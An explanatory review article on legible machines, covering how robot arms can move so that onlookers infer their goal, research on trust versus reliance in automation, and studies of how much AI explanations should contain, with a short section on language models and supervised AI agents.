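# Legible machines: what research shows about robots and AI designed to be understood at some cost in efficiency

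## What does it mean for a machine to be legible, and what does it cost?

A machine's behaviour or output is legible when it lets an observer quickly and confidently infer what the machine intends, or check what it has concluded. The standard example in robotics is an arm reaching for one of two objects, such as cups, that stand close together. If the arm takes the shortest path, its hand is most of the way there before an observer can tell which cup it will pick up. Swinging the hand out early, away from the other cup, lets the observer tell sooner but makes the hand travel further.

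Engineers have made similar trade-offs in other machines. They have built planning software that produces longer plans because people can follow them, statistical models with few enough parts for a person to read, and language models that set out their answers so that someone can check them, sometimes with a loss of accuracy. Measuring whether people benefit is harder than measuring these losses.

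Much of the work on legible machines belongs to human-computer interaction, the field that designs, builds and evaluates interactive computer systems and studies how people use them. This description roughly follows the 1992 definition by ACM SIGCHI, the field's professional body, as reproduced in *What's HCI?*, a University of Glasgow teaching slide. The field's name dates from the 1970s, and a 1983 book by Stuart Card, Allen Newell and Thomas Moran made it common. Roboticists and machine-learning researchers work on the same problem with overlapping vocabularies, so the terms need to be distinguished.

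### Telling the terms apart

People most often confuse legibility with predictability. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguished the two by what an observer is trying to infer. Legible motion lets her infer the goal from the movement, while predictable motion is what she would expect if she already knew the goal. Psychologists had described the same two inferences in people watching other people. If we see someone pour beans into a grinder, we infer that he wants coffee, and if we know that he wants coffee, we expect him to reach for the beans.

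An observer who has been told that the arm is going for the left cup expects the hand to go straight there, so the straight path is predictable and the wide swing looks odd. Someone who hasn't been told the goal can learn almost nothing about it from the straight path until late in the reach. With only one cup on the table, there is no conflict, because a direct reach is both expected and unambiguous. Dragan and Srinivasa think this is why people tend to assume that a robot moving as expected will automatically make its intentions clear.

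The difference between legible and predictable is easier to see in handwriting than in robots. People write carefully when others will read the page. In a diary they write out of habit, with as little effort as possible. A friend who opened the diary would expect the usual scrawl but might not be able to read it.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still uses the same two definitions and repeats the warning that exaggerated motion can raise legibility while lowering predictability. It adds that an arm can startle people by jittering or abruptly changing its route even when its goal is obvious.

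What counts as predictable also depends on the observer's mental model, the internal picture of how a system works that she uses to guess what it will do. Dragan and Srinivasa ran into this with HERB, a two-armed mobile robot. Their theory made the straight reach the predictable one, and viewers agreed when they watched a moving dot or a human arm. With HERB they did not. The researchers then asked five people without technical training how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers:

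- One thought the hand was so big that it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object.
- Another also expected a reach from the right, but because the robot would be more careful than a human.
- A third expected the joints to move one at a time, tracing two straight segments.
- A fourth had the hand come down from above.
- The fifth had it push against the other object as a prop.

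Five interviews prove little about people in general, but they do show a problem engineers face. An engineer can compute the shortest path without knowing what an observer believes about the machine, but needs that knowledge to compute the path the observer expects. Researchers who study whole plans rather than single movements use a related term, explicability, for how closely an agent's plan matches the one an observer would expect, given her understanding of the agent and its task.

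Besides changing how the arm moves, designers can add signals. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) cites a review by Pascher and colleagues that lists gaze cues, lights, displays and augmented-reality overlays alongside exaggerated motion. A small screen on the arm that reads "left cup, 80 per cent" is an example of transparency, which means showing a person a system's state, reasons, expected results or uncertainty. The arm can then take the straight path, and the onlooker will still know where it is going if she looks at the screen.

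An explanation is information about why a system produced an output or took an action. An explanation might be the line "The arm chose the left cup because the right one was empty", which isn't guaranteed to be true. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, describes cases where the advice is correct but the explanation is wrong, and the reverse. An interpretable model avoids this problem because a person can follow the model's own working without a second model to explain it. If the arm's entire rule is "take the nearest full cup", anyone who reads the rule knows why the arm took the left one and can predict what it will do when someone moves the cups.

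### Four costs

The recurring drawbacks of legibility in this research are extra time or distance, worse task performance, lower model accuracy, and the attention required of the person who has to watch or read.

The most visible drawbacks of legible motion are the extra time and distance. Motion planners ordinarily look for short, efficient trajectories, as *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes, and swinging early to one side to signal the goal makes the path less efficient. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same tradeoff for two adjacent targets, where the efficient straight line is ambiguous and an early curve makes the robot's intent clearer. The size of the detour depends on how the goals are arranged. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner exaggerated more when the two goals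 were closer together. For a goal with others on both sides, it found no better path than the direct one, since a swing either way would have suggested a neighbouring goal.

Legibility can make a machine worse at its task. When Dragan and Srinivasa put an obstacle in the scene, optimising for legibility pushed the path much closer to it than an observer would expect, because the hand had to exaggerate its movement in that direction. This made the reach clearer but worse by most ordinary standards. Past a certain point, more exaggeration keeps worsening performance without helping the observer. In a follow-up study with 90 people, viewers of a very exaggerated path were more inclined than viewers of a moderate one to think that the robot was heading for neither object.

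Machine-learning researchers worry that making a model legible may make it less accurate. A model simple enough to follow may leave out patterns that a larger one would use, and so make more mistakes, though it doesn't have to. The "legibility tax" is the accuracy a language model loses when its developers train it to give answers that are easy to check.

Attention is different because the person has to supply it. People weigh the benefit of thinking hard against the effort, and Raees and Papangelis report that this affects how they treat advice. They are less likely to accept a wrong suggestion when the right answer matters to them, as when it saves them from sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are judging the sentiment of a tweet. An explanation therefore does very little if nobody has a reason to read it. Careful handwriting takes more effort from the writer and less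 from the reader, and a robot arm's wide reach does the same for an onlooker, but a page of reasons can put the effort back on the person trying to understand.

### Three things the cost might buy

Designers accept these drawbacks hoping to improve trust, oversight or error detection. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will do what she needs. Oversight is her ability to follow the system's work and intervene in time. Error detection is the narrower task of noticing that a particular output or action is wrong. Someone standing by the table may say she trusts the arm but fail to see that it has picked up the wrong cup, or she may see the mistake and have no way to stop the arm.

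A design that raises everyone's trust in automation helps people who trust it too little but can endanger those who trust it too much. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that still supplies the field's usual definition of trust, describes both problems. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. More trust would hardly have helped that crew. In paper mills, however, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it corresponds to what the automation can do.

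Trust also needs to match the machine's ability in each condition, not only on average. Suppose the arm picks the right cup 95 times in 100 in daylight and 60 times in 100 in the dark. A person who trusts it equally in both conditions has what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that large changes in the machine's ability produce only small changes in her trust. A single trust rating at the end of the day would not show this.

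A deeper problem with trust ratings is that they measure an attitude, while oversight and error detection depend on behaviour. The relevant behaviour is reliance, which means whether a person accepts, changes or rejects a system's advice or action. Lee and See place trust partway along a chain, borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that engaging it is more work than doing the job by hand. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect whether she uses it.

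Researchers have sometimes used the word "trust" for both attitudes and behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a position paper on explainable AI, compares two experiments from 2019. Lai and Tan reported that explanations increased trust, which they measured as the share of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a survey scale and reported that explanations did not change it. The experiments measured different things, but a reader who sees only the word "trust" will think the results conflict.

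Trust ratings and reliance also diverge when researchers measure both. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that correlated the two across people and found that the correlation was on average "quite low". When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it, so a questionnaire alone would have overstated the change in behaviour.

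Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 active-duty military aviators a simulated multitasking job with automation available on four subtasks. The kind of subtask and the workload predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but neither their general propensity to trust technology nor their trust in this particular system did. With such a small sample, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and use, but its result is consistent with Patton and Wickens's. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students complained of AI's fabrications, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet relied on it heavily. They thought better of human experts but relied on them less, apparently because asking a person is socially harder.

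Trust still matters. Lee and See hold that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they distrust, although trust alone does not determine reliance. A questionnaire is the only sensible way to measure an attitude, but it is easy to mistake the answers for evidence of behavior, because they are usually the data researchers have. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, found that self-reported trust was the most common measure, often on scales that researchers had adapted for their own studies without testing their validity.

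More reliance is not always better, so even a perfect measure of how much people rely on a system would not show whether they rely on it appropriately, accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance. Both can lead to worse results. Among the aviators Ranes and colleagues tested, a 10 per cent increase in the use of automation went with a task score about one point higher, so pilots who used it less tended to do worse. But a person who accepts everything from an adviser that is right nine times in ten will catch none of its errors, even if she does better than she could alone.

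Her score does not show whether she judged the advice or merely went along with it. Raees and Papangelis make the same complaint about accuracy, the measure that most of the experiments in their review used. To tell which she did, an experimenter has to know what she thought before she saw the advice and include some cases in which the advice is wrong. Most of the experiments they reviewed now ask people for their own answer first, though researchers still disagree about how to score what people do after seeing the advice.

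## What has human-computer interaction research learned about making automation understandable?

Industrial plants have long employed people to watch automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why that job is hard. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers couldn't automate. The operators then get less practice than before and have harder problems to solve.

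An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may control the plant like a novice when she has to take over. She also takes over when the plant is already malfunctioning and she knows little about what it has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

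Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Some plants make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and she may have little basis for that.

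Bainbridge anticipated much of the later work on legible machines. She concluded that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically". Otherwise, operators who disagree with a decision cannot trace the disagreement back to the step where it began. Bainbridge did not measure how much efficiency a plant would lose, or whether its operators would catch more faults. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

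Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed automation's problems on missing feedback. His best example is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The loss would have swung the plane to the right, but the autopilot compensated increasingly until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The plane rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

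Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. The first officer would probably have mentioned that he was having to correct more and more. A remark like this helped in an incident a captain reported in 1987. The flight engineer said that one fuel tank was losing fuel when it should not have been. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been compensating for a serious fuel leak.

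That wheel had been turning in front of three people, and none of them had noticed. Norman concludes that having information available in the cockpit isn't enough if nothing draws the crew's attention to it. He supports this with a 1979 crash that involved no automation. The captain of a commuter plane became incapacitated while landing on Cape Cod, and the first officer did not realise it, partly because this captain rarely answered him anyway.

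Norman picked his three cases to illustrate an argument, so they cannot show how many accidents better feedback would prevent. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it well. Giving every instrument its own alarm had mostly produced many unreliable alarms. Bainbridge was more pessimistic than Norman about displays, since she thought an operator would not watch even a good one if the computer almost never failed. The flight engineer's remark avoided that problem because the captain didn't have to be looking for it.

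Norman thought automation was at its worst when it could take over a job but could not handle everything that might go wrong, or comment on what it was doing. He returned to this in a later essay on automated cars, written when California still required a trained driver to be ready to take over. He argued that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it come to expect it to work.

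### The two gulfs, and a thermostat

Norman also named two difficulties people have with any device. The gulf of execution is the gap between wanting a result and knowing how to get it. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the device is doing and what a person can tell about it.

A thermostat can have both a gulf of execution and a gulf of evaluation. Someone who wants a warmer room faces a gulf of execution if she can't find the dial or if it has no markings. Once she has turned it, the radiators may take 20 minutes to warm up. If nothing on the thermostat changes in the meantime, she faces a gulf of evaluation, because she can't tell whether it registered her request, whether she turned the dial far enough or whether the boiler is broken. Marking the dial helps with execution, and displaying the target temperature helps with evaluation.

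Bellotti and Edwards (2001), in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, used a thermostat to show how understanding a machine helps people find its faults. If a room is very hot but the thermostat displays a reasonable target, the owner can infer that the air conditioner isn't working properly, because she knows roughly how the system operates. If the thermostat were hidden and had no display, the air conditioning could perform just as well on a normal day, but she would find it much harder to tell a fault from a bad setting.

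Bellotti and Edwards wrote about context-aware systems, which sense their surroundings and act on what they infer. One such system redirected a person's phone calls to whichever office he had walked into. It could detect where he was, but not whether he would welcome a call there. Bellotti and Edwards therefore wanted these systems to be intelligible, meaning that they can show users what information they have, how they got it and what they are doing in response. This covers both transparency and explanation. They also wanted accountability, meaning that when people affect one another through a system, each can find out who is doing what.

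The pair had seen the effects of missing feedback in PEPYS, a system at the EuroPARC research laboratory that recorded people's movements and often incorrectly inferred what they were doing, without telling them. One of the pair, who took part in its evaluation, was surprised to learn that it had been tracking her before she volunteered to use it.

More feedback can also upset people. A system at Apple played sounds when other users opened the public folders on someone's hard drive. Some people were disturbed to discover how often strangers looked at files they had chosen to share, and a few felt invaded. They had learned something true and useful about the system, but they might well have given it a low score on a satisfaction questionnaire.

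Bellotti and Edwards turned these lessons into four design guidelines:

- Tell users what the system can do and how it currently understands the situation.
- Give feedback on what an action will do before the user takes it, and on what it has done afterwards.
- Disclose who is acting and what they are doing, especially when people share private information.
- Leave control with the user, above all where people's interests conflict.

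How a system gives users control should depend on how clear it is what they want. If it is nearly certain that someone wants calls forwarded, a phone system can forward them and offer an easy way to undo it. If there is serious doubt, it should ask first, and if there is no basis for a guess, it should list the options. This limits interruptions, so legibility takes less of the user's attention. Microsoft Word's automatic corrections annoyed people even though most were right, because the wrong ones were hard to stop or reverse.

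Other designers call an interface "seamful" if it deliberately shows a system's limits and joins, which a "seamless" interface would hide. In an example from Bellotti and Edwards, people at a conference might want to know whether their devices start sharing notes over infrared, which needs a clear line of sight, or over radio, which only needs the devices to be close together. Someone who knows the devices are using radio can work out that a stranger sitting behind her might be included.

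The guidelines come from argument and experience. Bellotti and Edwards did not run an experiment comparing systems that followed them with systems that did not. They also accepted that a designer might drop a guideline if following it had too great a drawback, such as slower responses.

### How much should an explanation contain?

Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who also worked on context-aware systems, sorted explanations by the question they answer. A "why" explanation gives the reason a system did something, such as "the heating is on because the room is at 17 degrees and the target is 20". A "why not" explanation gives the reason it did not do something else. For example, "the heating stayed off because a window is open" corrects the mental model of someone who expected it to come on. Other explanations list the inputs a system uses, describe its general method, state its certainty or let the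 user test what would happen if something changed. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, report that Lim and Dey found one of these types could help people understand the output of decision trees, models that make predictions through a series of simple tests.

Kulesza and colleagues asked how much such explanations should contain, and they distinguished soundness from completeness, which designers often treat as the same thing. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. If a thermostat uses the room temperature, the time of day and the weather forecast, an explanation that mentions only the temperature is sound but incomplete. One that covers all three but replaces a complicated formula with a simple rule is complete but less sound.

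To test the difference, the researchers built a music recommender from the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm. Each participant named five artists. The recommender found the 15 listeners with the most similar tastes and picked 20 more artists from what they played. It then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each of which predicted whether the participant would like a song from properties such as its loudness, tempo and energy.

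Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had picked each song. Five of them saw the medium version of the explanations, and each other version went to four people.

| Version | How it explained the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole method | Participants' understanding |
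|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 trees actually used | 15 | Yes | Three of the four highest scores |
| Medium | One tree that approximated the 100 | 10 | No | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 trees actually used | 5 | No | Among the worst |
| Complete but simplified | A single property, such as loudness | 15 | Yes | Second-highest average |

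Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to do best and the sound and complete one to overload people. They concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness. People who saw accurate details without the overview tended to get stuck on those details. Participants with the most accurate song explanations, with or without the overview, expressed more than twice as much uncertainty and need for more information as the others.

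Simplifying also had a drawback. The participants who saw the complete but simplified explanations thought they were well worth the effort, but gave the three lowest ratings for trust in them. One could not understand why the explanation kept returning to loudness and never mentioned energy. She was right to be suspicious, because the real system did use other properties. Lower trust here accompanied a more accurate view of the explanation, though the same people also wrongly rated their explanations as incomplete.

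In one study of a music recommender, every participant had a full list of the system's inputs, but each still assumed at some point that it used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. Only two people mentioned the figures showing how certain the system was. Better understanding also went with slightly lower satisfaction with the recommendations, so a designer who measured only satisfaction could have chosen the wrong explanation.

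Each group had only four or five people, so these differences are worth studying further but are not firm estimates. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a short, friendly explanation is the safe choice.

More recent work suggests that the order in which people receive information matters as well as the amount. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) compared summaries of an AI system's training data with detailed explanations that people either saw all at once or opened step by step. People who opened the detail step by step took in significantly more than summary readers, and reported a similar mental load. People who saw all the detail at once did not consistently write better critiques than summary readers. Participants still felt most comfortable with the summaries, so comfort was again a poor guide to understanding.

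### Correcting a system through its explanation

People have more reason to study an explanation if they can use it to change something. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built on this idea in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. Their system, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It used explanatory debugging, in which the system shows users the reasons for each prediction and users correct the system by editing those reasons.

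This requires a model simple enough to show. EluciDebug used a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each folder by multiplying the folder's share of the messages sorted so far by the probability of the new message's words, given the words already in that folder. The classifier then picks the folder with the higher score.

To see how a correction works, suppose the classifier knows 50 words, the messages in each folder contain 100 occurrences of those words in total, and "goalie" occurs three times in hockey and never in baseball. The classifier adds one imaginary occurrence of every word to each folder so that a word missing from a folder does not get a probability of zero. The probability of "goalie" is then (3 + 1) / (100 + 50), or 4 in 150, for hockey and 1 in 150 for baseball. One appearance of "goalie" in a message therefore multiplies the odds of hockey over baseball by four.

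EluciDebug displayed these probabilities as pairs of bars, one pair for each word. A user who thought "goalie" should count for more could drag its hockey bar upwards, which increased the number of imaginary occurrences. Raising that number from one to five makes the hockey probability 8 in 154, so the word now favours hockey almost eight to one. Users could also add and remove words or undo any change, and arrows showed how each edit altered the system's predictions and its confidence in them.

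Kulesza and colleagues wanted the explanations to be sound and complete but not overwhelming, so they initially limited the classifier to ten words. In earlier tests, using 50 words had not improved its accuracy.

They then gave 77 people half an hour to make the classifier as accurate as possible, starting from only ten sorted messages. Forty used the full EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could teach the classifier only by sorting more messages. The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses messages that belong in a folder or puts the wrong ones there.

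The people who got explanations reached an average F1 score of 0.85, against 0.77 for the others, and each of their corrections improved the classifier about twice as much. They also rated their version as more helpful, and there was no evidence that it felt like more work.

The result reversed when Kulesza and colleagues rebuilt the classifiers to use every word in the messages that people had sorted. The group without explanations now averaged 0.94, and the group with them 0.87. People who could edit the reasons had sorted an average of 47 messages, and three of them had sorted none. People who could only sort averaged 182. The editing tools had drawn people away from sorting, a simpler job that would eventually have produced a better classifier.

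This comparison also shows a possible drawback of readability. A list of ten words is easy to read and change, but a model that used every word learned much more from a large number of sorted messages. The readable version has the advantage when examples are scarce, as they would be for someone setting up a new email folder, but may lose it when there are plenty. Kulesza and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of correction.

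EluciDebug's users also scored 52 per cent higher than the other group on a test of how well they understood the classifier. Participants saw a few new messages and had to explain why the system would sort each one as it did. Part of the advantage came from the test itself, because EluciDebug's users could consult a list of important words like the one in the program and the other group could not. The score is therefore better evidence that people could use the explanation when they had it in front of them than that they would remember it later.

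### Would these lessons hold for language models?

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a post on a personal blog, applies Bainbridge's paper to office work done by AI agents, language-model systems that carry out whole tasks while a person supervises. The comparison seems reasonable, since someone who approves an agent's work all day gets little practice in doing it herself. But the analogy does not show how often such supervisors miss errors.

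Soundness is harder to carry over to language models. EluciDebug could show accurate reasons because its designers could display every part of the calculation, and Kulesza and colleagues left open whether other kinds of model would suit the method. A language model has far too many parts to display. It can answer a "why" question in fluent English, but that answer is more output from the same model and may not describe how the model produced its first answer. Users can correct it in plain words, which is easier than dragging a bar, but they can't see what the correction has changed inside the model.

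EluciDebug's participants could also tell for themselves whether a message was about hockey or baseball, so they needed the explanation to fix mistakes but not to find them. Many users of language models lack that advantage. The music study asked why the system had chosen a song, not whether the choice was good, so there was no right answer to check against. Neither experiment tested whether an explanation helps people notice errors they would otherwise miss, or reject wrong answers that look right.

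Both studies were also short. The sessions in the music study lasted less than two hours, and EluciDebug's users worked for 30 minutes, with something to do the whole time. Bainbridge's operators had to stay alert through long shifts in which nothing happened, and she expected their attention to fail after about half an hour.

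## How can a robot's movement show its goal?

Legibility is easier to define and measure in movement than in a control room or a music recommender, because anyone who guesses which cup a robot arm will pick up finds out within seconds whether the guess was right. Roboticists now have a formula for legibility, but before 2013 they mostly approached it indirectly. According to Dragan and Srinivasa, some tried to make robots move as people expected, some kept the arm where people could see it, and others borrowed techniques from animation, such as a small preparatory movement before the main one.

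In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) modelled an observer so that a robot could calculate how soon a path would reveal its goal. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) used the model to produce legible paths automatically.

### From movement to goal

The model assumes that people expect a robot to reach its goal efficiently. Psychologists call this expectation the principle of rational action and have found that even infants show surprise when an action does not fit its goal.

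The model measures efficiency with a cost, C, which assigns a number to every path ξ (the Greek letter xi). More efficient paths have lower costs. The cost might be the length of the path, or also include how close the hand comes to obstacles. It represents what the observer expects the robot to minimise, which may differ from what its engineers programmed it to minimise.

The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost. Any other path has a lower predictability score:

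Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Each extra unit of cost therefore makes a path seem about 2.7 times less likely to the observer, so a slightly curved reach is still plausible but a huge loop is not. Dragan chose this form in her 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, because it assumes as little as possible about the observer beyond the expected average cost.

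An observer who does not know the goal has to reason in the other direction. Suppose she has watched the hand move from its start, S, to its current position, Q. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible goal G:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) × P(G)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(G) is the prior, which is how likely she thought the goal was before the hand moved. P(S→Q | G) is the probability that a robot heading for G would have started with this movement. To calculate it exactly, the robot would have to add up the probabilities of all the paths that start this way and end at G, then divide by the total for all paths from S to G. That is too slow for an arm with many joints, so Dragan and her colleagues approximated each total using only the best path in it. The result is:

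P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The new symbols are:

- C[S→Q], the cost of the movement so far
- V_G(Q), the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G
- V_G(S), the lowest possible cost of getting from S to G
- Z, the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1

A goal becomes less likely if the robot's path would be a detour on the way to that goal. The approximation is exact if the cost function is quadratic, as it is in most of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, which use squared speeds.

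A path is legible if the true goal becomes likely early on. The legibility score is therefore an average of the true goal's probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the early moments:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G_true | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

ξ(t) is the position of the hand at time t, and f(t) is the weight given to that moment. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The start then counts the most and the very end counts for nothing. This makes sense because everyone knows the goal once the hand has arrived.

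### A worked example

In this example, the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), the right cup is at (1, 4) and the left cup is at (−1, 4). The robot is reaching for the right cup. The cost is the length of the path, and the observer initially thinks that either cup is equally likely to be the goal.

Both cups are √(1² + 4²) = √17 ≈ 4.12 units from the start, so V_G(S) is the same for both. The cost of the movement so far is also the same whichever cup the robot wants. Both terms cancel, and only the remaining distances to the two cups matter:

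P(right | S→Q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(distance to left cup − distance to right cup)))

A quarter of the way along the straight path, the hand is at (0.25, 1). The right cup is √(0.75² + 3²) ≈ 3.09 units away and the left cup is √(1.25² + 3²) ≈ 3.25 units away. The difference is about 0.16, so the observer's probability for the right cup is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.16)) ≈ 0.54, only slightly better than chance.

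Suppose the hand instead goes diagonally to (1, 1) and then straight up to the cup. At (1, 1) the right cup is 3 units away and the left cup is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.61 units away. This difference of 0.61 raises the probability to 0.65. The path is √2 + 3 ≈ 4.41 units long, about 7 per cent longer than the straight one.

This comparison slightly favors the detour, because the hand travels further to reach (1, 1) than to reach (0.25, 1). It would be fairer to compare the paths after the hand has completed the same share of each.

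| Share of the path completed | Probability of the right cup, straight path | Probability of the right cup, path through (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| One half | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 0.77 |

With f(t) = T − t, these four moments get weights in the ratio 4:3:2:1. The weighted average is about 0.56 for the straight path and 0.60 for the detour. A full calculation would work the same way but use every moment.

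The probabilities depend on how strongly the observer reacts to extra distance. If each unit of length counted double, the observer would give the right cup a probability of 0.58 at (0.25, 1) and 0.77 at (1, 1). Dragan folds the factor that sets the strength of this reaction into C, so anyone using the model has to choose its value or fit it to real people.

The observer's prior matters too. Someone who began 70 per cent sure that the robot was reaching for the left cup would still favour it when the hand reached (1, 1), giving the right cup a probability of 0.44. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest using the prior to represent what people think a robot can do, since someone who believes its hand is too big for a cup won't expect it to reach for that cup.

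### Why exaggeration needs a limit

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner for legible motion starts with the most predictable path, stored as a series of points. It calculates which way to move each point to raise the legibility score, spreads the changes smoothly along the path, and repeats. Exaggeration, one of Disney's twelve principles of animation, emerges from this calculation without being programmed in. Changing f(t) moves the exaggeration earlier or later in the reach.

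However, nothing limits how far the planner bends the path. In the worked example, moving the corner of the path from (1, 1) to (2, 1) raises the right cup's probability at the corner from 0.65 to 0.75 and makes the path 31 per cent longer than the straight line. With the corner at (5, 1), the probability is 0.85, but the path is almost two and a half times as long as the straight line, and at the corner the hand is further from the right cup than when it started.

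Few onlookers would be 85 per cent sure of the robot's goal at that point, and they might think it was broken. The formula gives such a high probability because the cost of the movement so far cancels out. The modelled observer only compares the two cups, ignoring how strange the movement would be for either, and cannot conclude that the robot is reaching for neither. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with two goals and their squared-speed cost, moving the path further from the wrong goal always raises the score, so there is no limit to how unpredictable the planner can make the path.

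Their solution was to set a maximum cost, β:

C[ξ] ≤ β

They call the set of paths that meet this condition a trust region, because it is where they trust the model of the observer. Below the limit, the planner improves the path as before. Once the path reaches the limit, the planner drops the part of each change that would take the path over it. In the worked example, a β of 4.5 would allow the path through (1, 1), which is 4.41 units long, and rule out the path through (2, 1), which is 5.40.

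A trust region keeps the planner away from paths where the model's assumptions about people are badly wrong, but it doesn't correct those assumptions, as Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge. Engineers also need an experiment to decide where to set the limit, because the formula doesn't determine it.

### Did people recognise the goal sooner?

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa first tested whether legible and predictable paths differ in the way the model implies. They recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants watched slowed-down videos in which a dot, the robot HERB or a human reached for one of two objects close together. The reach was either direct or exaggerated. The researchers kept HERB's timing, elbow and fingers the same in both versions, and cropped out the human's head so that participants couldn't follow the person's gaze.

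Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which object the hand was going for. A wrong guess scored 0, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated reaches and 5.73 for the direct ones, while random guesses at random times would have averaged 2.5. Exaggeration helped less when a human was reaching than when the dot or HERB was. Viewers of the exaggerated human reach usually guessed correctly, but they took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that we have such firm expectations about human movement that even a small oddity makes us hesitate.

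Other participants drew the path they expected, then watched the video and rated how well it matched from 1 to 7. On average, the direct reaches scored 0.8 points higher, as the model predicted. HERB was the exception, because its exaggerated reach matched people's expectations at least as well as the direct one. The researchers count the result for the human as a success, but the 2014 article and Dragan's thesis both give a p-value of 0.28, which is far from significant. This may be a misprint for 0.028.

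Both effects were small. The choice between a direct and an exaggerated path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in each of people's guessing scores and ratings. HERB's exaggeration was modest, with a legibility score of 0.67 against 0.63 for the direct reach. Dragan and Srinivasa mainly blame the cost function, which did not match what each viewer expected.

For the experiment on trust regions, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 320 people and got 297 usable responses. Each person watched a video of a dot taking one of seven paths towards one of two goals. One path was direct, and the other six used β values doubling from 10 to 320. The videos lasted 28 seconds so differences in reaction time would hardly matter. Participants again stopped the video when they felt confident of the goal.

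This time the path explained about 20 per cent of the variation in scores. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct one, and the average score was highest at β = 40. Legibility did not fall significantly even at β = 320, although the researchers had expected it to fall beyond some point.

The individual answers suggested why. With a very large β, people tended either to guess almost immediately, from the early swing, or to wait until the robot arrived, so the score could not reflect how confusing the middle of the path was. In the 90-person follow-up, Dragan and Srinivasa showed viewers the first half of a path and asked them to name the goal and rate their confidence. People were more confident and more often correct with the β = 40 path than with the direct path or the β = 320 path.

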